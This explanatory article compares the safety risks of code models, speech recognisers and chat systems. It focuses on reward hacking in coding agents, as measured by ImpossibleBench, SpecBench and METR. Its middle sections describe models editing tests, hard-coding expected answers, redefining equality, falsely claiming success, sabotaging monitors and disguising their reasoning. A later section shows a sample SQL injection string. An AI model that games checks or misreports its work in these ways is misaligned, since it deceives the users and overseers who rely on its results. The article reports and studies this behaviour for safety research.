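# Safety risks of code-generating and speech-recognition models, compared with chat systems

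## What are code models and speech recognisers, and how do they differ from chat systems?

A code model is a language model trained or adapted to write computer programs. A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text, a task called automatic speech recognition (ASR). Both are closely related to chat systems, which are language models trained for conversation, like the one behind ChatGPT. For safety, how these models are built matters less than how their output is used. A person reads a chat system's reply, but a computer runs a program and a clinic or court files a transcript, often before anyone has looked at the output closely.

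### Tokens, prediction and training

Code models, speech recognisers and chat systems are all neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. The networks learn their behaviour from examples instead of having it programmed by hand. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the examples and adjusts the weights to reduce errors. Most leading general-purpose models share one network design, the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The transformer also brought large gains in speech recognition.

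A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. An English token averages three to four characters, according to Real Python's glossary entry *token*. A vocabulary made for prose represents code inefficiently. Python, for example, uses indentation to mark which lines belong together, so its files contain many long runs of spaces. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, an early OpenAI code model whose vocabulary had extra tokens for runs of spaces of different lengths. This change alone reduced the number of tokens needed to represent code by about 30%.

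Training begins with prediction, a stage called pre-training. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next:

P(next token | tokens so far)

The training algorithm raises the probability of the token that really did come next, over an enormous body of text. To write something new, software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the same loop for chatbots. For many speech recognisers the only change to the formula is one more condition:

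P(next token | tokens so far, sound)

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the text-writing half of Whisper, OpenAI's widely copied speech recogniser, as "an audio-conditional language model". Like chat and code models, it predicts what text usually comes next, using a formula that has no term for truth. The predicted text is often correct but sometimes merely plausible, whether it is an answer, a line of code or a sentence in a transcript.

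A model that has only been pre-trained is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions, according to documentation from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It may respond to a question with a list of similar questions, because that is how the text might have continued on a web page. Developers correct this with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning has the model produce outputs, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For conversation, the score usually comes from human judgements of which reply is better. For mathematics and code, a program can often do the scoring by checking the answer or running the code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this variant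 reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Refusal comes from the same training process. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with polite refusals, and score complying with such requests below declining them. They also have to mark down refusals of harmless requests, or the model becomes useless. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread across the model's weights, and later training can erode it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes does this by accident. A company that adapts a chat model for a narrower job therefore can't assume that it will still refuse harmful requests.

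Partly for this reason, developers don't rely on the model alone. They build it into a system, which is the finished product with its interface, tools and filters on inputs and outputs. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. Layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring is called defence-in-depth. More developers were adopting this strategy by late 2025, according to a key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

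### What goes in and what comes out

The original Codex took a written description of a small task and returned a Python function. A teacher might type "average the marks in this column, leaving out absent pupils" and get back a few lines that do it. Most code models also take in the surrounding program, so that the new code fits it. Chen and colleagues judged Codex's functions by running them against tests, whereas researchers typically judged prose by rules of thumb or by asking people. Few other things that language models write can be checked mechanically like this, though code can pass its tests and still be wrong.

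A coding agent is a code model that also runs commands, edits files and uses tools until it has finished a task. For example, a programmer might ask it to find out why a website's login page fails. The agent opens files, changes some, runs the site's tests, reads the error messages and tries again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a published report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards, describes one such agent. By default, the agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no network access, and can edit files only in the current project. Users can loosen both limits. The limits lower the risk that text from outside hijacks the agent, that private data leaks out, or that the agent changes files elsewhere on the computer, but it can still do damage inside the project. The card also warns that an ordinary instruction such as "clean the folder" can lead the agent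 to run a command that destroys data, whereas a chat system would only reply with advice. OpenAI tries to reduce this danger by training the model itself.

A speech recogniser turns sound into text. Whisper, for example, processes a recording in 30-second pieces. Phones use speech recognition to show voicemails as text. A more serious use is the AI scribe, a product that records a medical consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. The person speaking may never type an instruction or see the result. In a consultation, the doctor is the customer, but the patient says most of what matters.

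The table compares the three uses in typical cases, but there are many exceptions. For example, people paste code from a chat window and run it, and a journalist may check every line of a transcript against the recording.

| | Chat system | Code model or coding agent | Speech recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the output is for | Someone reads it | A computer runs it | Someone files it, or copies it into another document |
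| Who checks it, and when | The user, while reading | A programmer and automated tests, ideally before the program goes into use; with an agent, sometimes only after a command has taken effect | Whoever signs or files the text, if they read it closely; otherwise a later reader, perhaps months on |
| Who suffers from an error | Mostly the user, or people the user advises | The user, and anyone who depends on the software or whose data it holds | Mostly the person on the recording: a patient, a caller, a witness |
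| Is that person the user? | Usually | Sometimes | Often not |
| Does refusal make sense? | Yes, when someone asks for help with harm | In part: the same code can serve an attacker or a defender | Rarely: a missing passage is itself an error |

The last row needs some explanation. A chat system that declines to explain how to make a poison deliberately withholds something the user wanted. With code, the request often doesn't reveal the purpose. A program that searches a network for weak passwords can help attackers, but it is also a standard tool for security maintenance, and OpenAI writes in the same system card of trying to impede attackers while keeping such abilities easily available to defenders. Withholding harmful content mostly makes little sense for a speech recogniser, because the content is already in the recording before the model runs. If a caller threatens someone, the police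 need the threat word for word, and a deaf viewer needs captions for the ugly parts of a film too.

Withholding output does suit a speech recogniser in one case, when nobody has spoken. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper to produce a special marker for stretches without speech. This behaviour keeps the transcript accurate and has little to do with harmful requests. Training a model to refuse requests in conversation does not teach it.

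### Why one error rate means three different things

Suppose a chat system, a code model and a speech recogniser each get one unit in a hundred wrong.

A chat system's output consists of individual statements. If one in a hundred is false, that is a nuisance, and it can be worse, because people tend to ask about things they don't know and so are badly placed to spot the mistake. But the reader can still notice that an answer seems odd, ask again or look it up before acting, and the other 99 statements remain true.

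Because the parts of a program depend on one another, one wrong line can make the whole program wrong. If each line of a 200-line program has a 99% chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole program is right is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Real mistakes cluster, so this figure only illustrates how a small error rate per line can become a large one per program. Some mistakes are easy to catch because they stop the program with an error message, but the more troublesome ones leave it running. For example, a billing program that rounds in the wrong direction will do so for every customer until someone adds up the figures by hand.

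For the medical record the usual measure is the word error rate, or WER:

WER = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words actually spoken

A ten-minute consultation might contain 1,500 words, so a WER of 1% means about fifteen errors. Fourteen of them could be minor, such as a lost "the" or a misspelt street name, while the fifteenth could drop the "no" from "no history of seizures" or change a dose from fifteen milligrams to fifty. WER counts all of these errors equally. Radford and colleagues objected that it also penalises harmless differences of style, so a transcript any human would accept can score badly. They standardised the spelling and formatting of both texts before counting, which removes some of those penalties but doesn't make serious errors count for more than minor ones.

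A wrong word in a medical transcript is hard to notice because the sentence around it still reads fluently, and the next doctor has only the text, not the recording. The doctor gets no error message, as a programmer might when code fails, and can't ask the transcript a follow-up question, as a user can with a chat system.

### Who can still see the model in use

The developer may also notice when something goes wrong, depending on how it releases the model. If a company keeps the model on its own computers and lets customers send requests over the internet, it can watch for abuse and fix any flaws it finds for everyone at once. If it releases the model with open weights, anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's supervision. Tse and colleagues distinguish this from full open source, because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the software that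 produced the model. They also stress that a company can open a closed model later but can't recall copies of an open one. Users of those copies get a correction only if they choose to install it.

Open weights are common in speech recognition, and Whisper is free to download. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a public ranking of speech recognisers, listed 86 models in March 2026 and classed 74 as open. That surely overstates the share of open models in actual use, since the ranking is hosted on Hugging Face, a site built for sharing open models, and depends partly on contributions from model makers. Still, a hospital or police force that wants to transcribe recordings without any outside company knowing about it has many open models to choose from.

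### How the boundary had moved by late 2026

Until recently, code models were separate from general-purpose language models. OpenAI made the first Codex by fine-tuning a general language model on public programs, and shut it down in 2023 in favour of general-purpose models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*. OpenAI reused the Codex name in May 2025 for a new code model and the agent software around it. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* recommended GPT-5-Codex only for coding tasks, in contrast to the general-purpose GPT-5.

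GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the last of that separate line. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes its successor, GPT-5.4, as the first mainline reasoning model to include GPT-5.3-Codex's coding ability. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT, the Codex agent and the service it sells to other developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the same arrangement for a newer model in September. "Codex" is now the name of a product that runs on a general model.

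Code and chat systems now differ mostly in how they are used. The same model can write a paragraph about databases in one setting and a command that empties a database in another, depending on the permissions it has been given. This complicates testing. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI published results from its usual conversational safety tests but said it did not believe they reflected real-world risk for a model focused on coding. Merging chat and code models doesn't solve this problem, because conversational tests still only cover how a model talks.

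Speech recognition has moved less far, and by a different route. Some recognisers now use a large language model as the component that writes the text. Srivastav and colleagues note that these components "can function as standalone text language models". Only twelve of the open models in their ranking had one, but they took six of the top ten places for short English recordings.

The Qwen-Audio ASR Team's *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Alibaba. The half that writes text began as one of Alibaba's Qwen language models. The recogniser was trained in much the same stages as a chat system, including fine-tuning on instructions and then reinforcement learning, but the main reward was for a low word error rate rather than a reader's approval. Along with the audio, it takes written instructions that can specify which languages to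 expect, what was said earlier and which names to watch for. Another instruction turns on polishing, which removes ums and repetitions and keeps only the final version when speakers correct themselves, so "fifteen, sorry, fifty milligrams" becomes "fifty milligrams".

The team describes the output as text that people can review, share or archive with minimal editing. That is an improvement for a dictated email, but in a witness statement the hesitation might have been the important part, and readers of the polished version couldn't tell it had been there. OpenAI has taken a similar step with the models in its *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe*, which accept a free-form written description of the recording along with the audio. In May 2026, however, OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) still introduced separate audio models for conversation, translation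 and transcription.

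## How are code models trained, and why can code that passes its tests be wrong?

A code model first learns to imitate existing programs, good and bad. Developers then train it to write programs that pass tests. Imitation tends to make the model match the quality of the surrounding code, and training on tests may lead it to find ways to pass them without solving the problem. The original Codex of 2021 is the clearest example of the imitation stage, because OpenAI described its training in far more detail than it gives for its current models.

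### Learning from public programs

In May 2020 Chen and colleagues gathered Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They discarded files that looked machine-generated, had extremely long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 gigabytes. None of these filters checked whether the code worked. The team then fine-tuned language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with up to 12 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens. To their surprise, starting from a model already trained on English text gave no better results than starting from scratch, though it made training faster.

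They measured the result with HumanEval, a collection of 164 small programming problems. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published exercises, which the model might have memorised. Each problem has a function name, a description in English and an average of 7.7 tests. One of the easiest is to write a function that adds one to every number in a list. Older benchmarks often compared a program's text with a reference solution instead of running the program, but Codex's wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than its right ones did.

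The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none.

Tests catch only mistakes in the cases they cover. Another HumanEval problem asks for the longest text in a list, or the first of them if several are equally long. One of Codex's attempts sorted the texts by length and returned the last. This works unless texts tie for longest, in which case it returns the wrong one. HumanEval's tests include a tie, so they caught the error. A test suite without one would have passed the function, and a programmer reading it quickly might well have missed the error too.

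Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned Codex further on problems with known solutions. They took about 10,000 from programming competitions and interview practice sites, and about 40,000 from functions they recorded running in open-source projects. Some problem descriptions were so vague that a test might reject a valid solution. To remove these, the team had Codex attempt every problem 100 times and dropped those it never solved. The resulting model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt. Tests had helped select its training problems, but Codex-S still learned by imitating the reference solutions.

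### What pass@k measures

Codex did much better with several attempts. The standard measure of this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes a problem's tests. To estimate it, researchers generate a larger number of programs, n, and count how many pass, c. For each problem they then calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

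Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and three pass. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten, C(7, 5) = 21 contain only failures. So pass@5, the chance that at least one of the five passes, is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues used this formula with 200 programs per problem. They show that a simpler estimate, which treats attempts as independent, is biased. In this example, it gives each attempt a 30% chance of passing, so pass@5 is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.83.

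In this example, the same model scores 0.3 on pass@1 and 0.92 on pass@5 for the same problem. The higher score is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five programs works. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that already knows the tests. Programmers who accept suggestions as they type have no such oracle. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex-S produced at least one passing program for 77.5% of HumanEval problems. When the team instead picked the attempt with the highest average probability per token, the figure fell to 44.5%.

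### Long instructions and buggy surroundings

In one experiment in the Codex paper, the researchers wrote thirteen simple text operations, such as "convert the string to lowercase" and "remove every third character from the string", and chained them into longer instructions. Each added step cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. At a factor of 2.5, four extra steps would reduce a pass rate of 80% to about 2%. The researchers point out that a person who can chain two such steps can chain ten. Codex had evidently not learned the procedure the way a programmer does. Models have since become much better at following long instructions, but a related weakness has appeared in much larger programs.

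The other experiment tested how flawed code in the prompt affects what Codex writes. The researchers wrote solutions to 30 HumanEval problems with subtle but common bugs, such as counting one item too many, so that the code ran without an error message but gave a wrong answer. Before each new problem, they showed the model three solved examples, either all correct or all buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Instructing the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little.

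Code models are trained to predict the next token. In the training data, sloppy code tends to follow sloppy code, so a model that predicts well will continue a sloppy file with more sloppy code. A chat system also tends to match the style of its input, but the user sees the result. A code model is often used in old projects with undiscovered bugs, and it may add similar ones.

### Misaligned or merely incompetent?

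Chen and colleagues used this result to separate two kinds of failure. A model is incompetent if it can't do what the user wants. They call it misaligned if it gives the user something worse than it could have, even though it can tell which output the user wants. The distinction matters for forecasting because incompetence should fade as models improve, whereas misalignment may persist or get worse.

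The buggy-code experiment gives good evidence for one part of the definition, that Codex could do better, because the same model did do better after correct examples. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is weaker, because the researchers assumed without testing that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to recognise the instruction to write correct code.

They also considered whether the buggy examples might have been so unfamiliar that they confused the model. That would be a lack of robustness, a form of incompetence. They reasonably thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub is full of poor code and the bugs were of a common sort. However, the growth of the gap with model size is weaker evidence than it looks. The smallest Codex model solved only 2% of HumanEval at the first attempt, so buggy examples could hardly make it much worse, and the gap was bound to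 widen somewhat as the models improved.

The definition is also rather broad, because it counts a model as capable of anything that a modest amount of fine-tuning can bring out. The extra training that produced Codex-S used less than a tenth as many tokens as the training of Codex itself, yet Codex-S solved problems that Codex had failed. Under this definition, some of Codex's ordinary failures were arguably misalignment, though few people would call them that. The distinction between misalignment and inability works better for later models, which solve a benchmark's normal problems but visibly switch to another method when they can't solve a problem honestly.

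### How tests became the reward

Codex and Codex-S learned to predict programs that people had written. Current models also undergo reinforcement learning on programs they write themselves, and tests often supply the score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with teaching the company's reasoning models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a typical small-scale version of this training. The researchers took hard problems from programming competitions and turned the sample inputs and outputs into at most ten automatic checks per problem. The model wrote a function, software ran the checks, and the reward combined the results with a score for formatting the reasoning correctly. An algorithm called GRPO then adjusted the model's weights, and the cycle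 ran 500 times.

GRPO has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts with each other. In its simplest form, each attempt receives

advantage = its reward − the average reward of the group

and the algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Imagine eight attempts at a problem that the model can't yet solve. Seven are honest and fail, for a reward of 0. The eighth tricks the checking software and gets a reward of 1. The average is 0.125, so the trick has an advantage of 0.875 and each honest attempt has −0.125. The algorithm will strengthen the trick and discourage honest work, including attempts that were nearly right.

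If all eight attempts had passed honestly, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. Developers therefore need problems near the limit of what the model can do, which is also where an attempt that passes by a trick stands out most from the others.

This is reward hacking, earning the score without doing the task that the score was meant to measure. In the competition experiment it took two forms, which the researchers call "exit-code" and "conftest". A program signals success by ending with exit code zero, so one that quits early with that code can appear to have passed. Conftest is a settings file that a popular testing tool loads before it starts, and code placed there can change the reported results. The researchers inspected 400 submissions that their automatic criterion had classed as hacks, and all 400 were.

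Researchers commonly call this cheating, whatever goes on inside the model. The model's written reasoning sometimes makes it look deliberate. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Joseph Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reproduces notes that OpenAI models wrote during training. One model planned to "circumvent verify to always return true", so that a checking step would approve anything.

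Rogero calls the claim that training strengthens successful cheating almost true by definition, but he also collects some evidence for it. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen models compared training runs with and without a block on one kind of cheating, and found that agents tried other commands to get around the block. In a study by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 model increasingly favoured the grader over people's instructions when the two conflicted, as training went on.

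### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

It is hard to measure how often models cheat, because a successful cheat gets the same score as a real solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. It modifies two existing benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, which has short self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which has real faults to fix in larger open-source projects. One version changes the expected answer in a single test so that it contradicts the written description. Another adds a test that contradicts an existing one. Any program that passes must have broken the instructions, so the pass rate measures how often models cheat.

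The models could read and edit the test files and submit up to ten times. Their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had a changed answer, but on only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks.

Passing the contradictory version is fairly strong evidence of cheating, because no program can legitimately pass two tests that demand different results. In that version, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. The version with a changed test is less clear, because the change could be seen as a sort of instruction that some programmers would want the model to obey.

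Zhong and colleagues found that models used four methods to pass the tests. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for a test's input and returned the expected answer, or that counted how often it had run and returned a different one the second time. The fourth method was to redefine "equals" so that any comparison with the model's answer came out true. Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests on the contradictory tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

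These rates come from tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, so they measure what a model tends to do when it gets stuck rather than how often it cheats in ordinary work. Models can get stuck in ordinary work too, because programmers often give agents tasks with a faulty test.

### When passing is easy and the program still fails

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used tasks that were entirely possible. They asked agents to build 30 substantial programs, from a small tool that reads data files to an operating system kernel whose reference version ran to about 110,000 lines. Each task came with a full written description and a set of visible tests that checked features one at a time. The researchers kept back a second set that used the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables or group the rows, and a hidden test would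 do both in one query. The measure is a simple subtraction:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between the two pass rates was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its search for a solution. The worst gap was 21 points for programs whose reference version was under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those above 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. More rounds of work did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings it widened. One agent asked to build a compiler, which translates programs into a form a computer can run, instead produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs.

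Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. The lookup table is plainly reward hacking, but an agent that builds each feature separately and fails to make them work together may simply not be good enough at designing large programs. Codex had trouble with chained steps for a similar reason. The study's results partly support this explanation, because weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if the cause were lack of skill. The distinction matters little to the person who ordered the program, who in either case gets a database that passes its tests but breaks on the first complicated query.

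This also helps to explain why the results of two benchmarks seem to conflict. ImpossibleBench found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. SpecBench found smaller gaps in more capable models. The benchmarks measure overlapping but different things. A more capable model is less likely to need to cheat on a possible task, but it can also find more ways to cheat on an impossible one.

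### Cheating that spoils the measurement

Reward hacking can also hide how capable a model is. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model's trial submissions included code it had hidden there to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

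METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when a model succeeds at it half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure. Counting cheating as success raised it to over 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a sound measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also warned that the wording of a task and the surrounding prompts can influence how often a model cheats.

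Public benchmarks have a related problem because their answers are often online. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench. According to Rogero's account, the auditing model judged that Claude had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts. Programmers routinely look up fixes, but when a model does so, the benchmark no longer measures whether it can find one itself. Speed tests can also be gamed. The notes in *Reward Hacking* on an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview describe how the model had to speed up some training code and moved the slow part to where it wasn't timed.

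Users encounter the same behavior outside benchmarks. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studied records of real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports that it found high rates of both and rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe. According to the trade publication R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged in its card for GPT-5.6 "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". A false claim of success is a conversational fault as well as a coding fault, and it can deprive users who don't read the code of their only warning that something is wrong.

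### What reduces it

Zhong and colleagues tried several ways to reduce cheating on their contradictory tests. The table gives cheating rates before and after two of them. The strict instructions told the model to stop and explain if a test was flawed. The exit was a phrase the model could submit to hand the task to a human.

| Remedy | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
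| Strict instructions | Short problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions | Larger projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions | Larger projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| An exit | Larger projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| An exit | Larger projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The exit reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models did worse on the original tasks, which could be solved without cheating. Making the test files read-only preserved performance on those tasks and stopped the models from editing the tests, but it didn't prevent the other three methods of cheating. Another language model that read the transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on larger projects.

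Firm instructions do not always work as well as they did in the first row. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), researchers planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as near-copies of the test data among the training data. Judges classed 57.1% of the submitted solutions as reward hacking. A prompt that drew attention to the validity of the result lowered the rate by only about six percentage points. The strict ImpossibleBench prompt probably worked better because it described the exact trap and gave the model something else to do, but developers can rarely describe a trap in advance.

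Developers can also penalise cheating during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether such penalties carry over to a new situation. OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the model has to extract a secret text, and planted a second secret in the equipment around the exercise. The second secret was easier to take but off limits. At the highest reasoning effort and without the safeguards of the released product, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task honestly in 1.3% of runs.

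OpenAI had not trained Astra on planted secrets of this kind, so the result is some evidence of a general improvement. Anthropic also reports progress on a related fault. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has finished a task.

In June, before Astra came out, METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer obvious faults, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The zero result on the planted secrets is still some evidence, because an attack leaves traces whatever the model writes about it. But OpenAI acknowledges that the result doesn't establish how the model behaves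 when nothing about the situation resembles a test.

Training models directly against suspicious reasoning can teach them to disguise their reasoning while they continue to cheat, according to work by OpenAI researchers that Rogero cites. METR credited OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol this way.

### From bad code to bad conversation

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code can also affect its answers outside programming. They fine-tuned chat models on examples in which an assistant supplies code with security vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It was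 strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight code model from Alibaba.

In the control conditions, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so learning to code is not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code did not have it either when the examples presented the code as educational, as if for a lesson on security. The code was still vulnerable, and only the reason for writing it had changed. A plausible explanation is that the model picks up what the examples imply about the assistant. Writing flawed code for a teacher is helpful, but slipping the same flaws into a customer's program without saying so is careless or hostile, and a model trained to act that way in code may act that way elsewhere.

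*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to narrow fine-tuning eroding a model's existing safety training. This fits the earlier observation that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but it is hard to reconcile with the controls. If fine-tuning on code simply eroded safety training, secure code should have done so too. This explanation therefore needs to account for why flawed code does so much more damage when it has no stated purpose than when its stated purpose is innocent.

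It is also hard to judge from the experiment how often this happens by accident, because few companies would deliberately fine-tune a chat model on nothing but vulnerable code, and the size of the effect varied between models. Later work at Anthropic came closer to normal practice, since ordinary training can teach a model to cheat on tests without anyone intending it. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. In Rogero's summary, these models also showed far more deception, disrupted the software that monitored them and sabotaged safety research.

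The most successful remedy in that study, called inoculation prompting, resembles the educational control. The developers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. It still learned to hack, but as a way of following instructions, and its wider misbehaviour decreased. Nobody fully understands why this works, and the developers recommend it only alongside other protections. Jan Dubiński and colleagues showed in 2026 that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it until something in the context triggers it. A passage in Anthropic's written principles for Claude seems to serve a similar purpose to inoculation prompting, since it permits unintended strategies in faulty training environments. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.1 was far more likely than any other model to edit that passage.

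Anthropic also tried reinforcement learning from human judgements of replies, the standard remedy for chat systems. This training removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only by talking to it would have concluded that the problem was gone.

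## How secure is the code that models write?

Code can pass all its tests and still let an attacker in. This can happen even when the model isn't reward hacking, because users say what a program should do and rarely mention what it must prevent.

### Two functions that pass the same test

Many websites keep their accounts in a database and look them up with queries in a language called SQL. This Python function builds a query by joining strings:

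```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

This one does the same job safely:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

An obvious test is to look up "alice" and check that Alice's account comes back. Both functions pass. Now suppose that a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` into the name box. The first function pastes this into the query, which becomes

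```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

One always equals one, so the database returns every account. In the second function, the question mark is a placeholder. The database receives the name separately, searches for a user with that exact name and finds none.

Programmers call this flaw SQL injection. The surname O'Brien would also break the first function, because the apostrophe ends the text early, so a tester who tried a name like that might notice something wrong. Many other flaws are even less likely to show up in testing.

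Both stages of a code model's training can lead it to write the unsafe version. Public code contains thousands of queries built by joining strings, and Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) argues that models learn common patterns rather than correct ones. Reinforcement learning doesn't help if the reward comes only from functional tests, since the safe and unsafe versions earn the same score.

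### From Copilot to current agents

In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool that then ran on Codex. They gave it 89 scenarios in which a programmer could easily introduce a known type of flaw, and about 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. The figure applies only to these deliberately risky scenarios, not to all the code Copilot wrote, though later papers sometimes omit that qualification.

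Veracode, a company that sells software for finding security flaws, has run the same test repeatedly since 2025. The test has 80 tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, with five for each combination of language and flaw type. The model completes a function from a comment that doesn't mention security, and Veracode's scanner checks the result. Each task can be solved securely or insecurely. By spring 2026, the company had tested over 150 models, which wrote secure code in 55% of tasks. In July, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported an average of 56%.

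How often models write secure code varies widely by type of flaw. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models passed 83% of tasks on SQL injection and 87% on weak cryptography. They passed only 15% on cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker plant a script that runs in other visitors' browsers, and 12% on log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records. A model that always got the first two right and the last two wrong would score 50%, so an overall pass rate near 55% depends heavily on which flaws are tested.

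*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses real vulnerabilities from open-source C and C++ projects. The researchers traced each flaw to the change that introduced it, restored the project to its state just before, and asked an agent to make the same change. The description again left out security. To grade the result, they ran the project's tests, an input known to trigger the original flaw, and a scanner that looked for new ones. Of 4,993 vulnerabilities, 105 passed the researchers' checks and became tasks. The best combination of agent and model, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks.

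The benchmark includes only tasks that a human programmer got wrong, so the comparable human score is zero by construction. The result shows that agents make many of the same mistakes as people, but it can't show that they make more.

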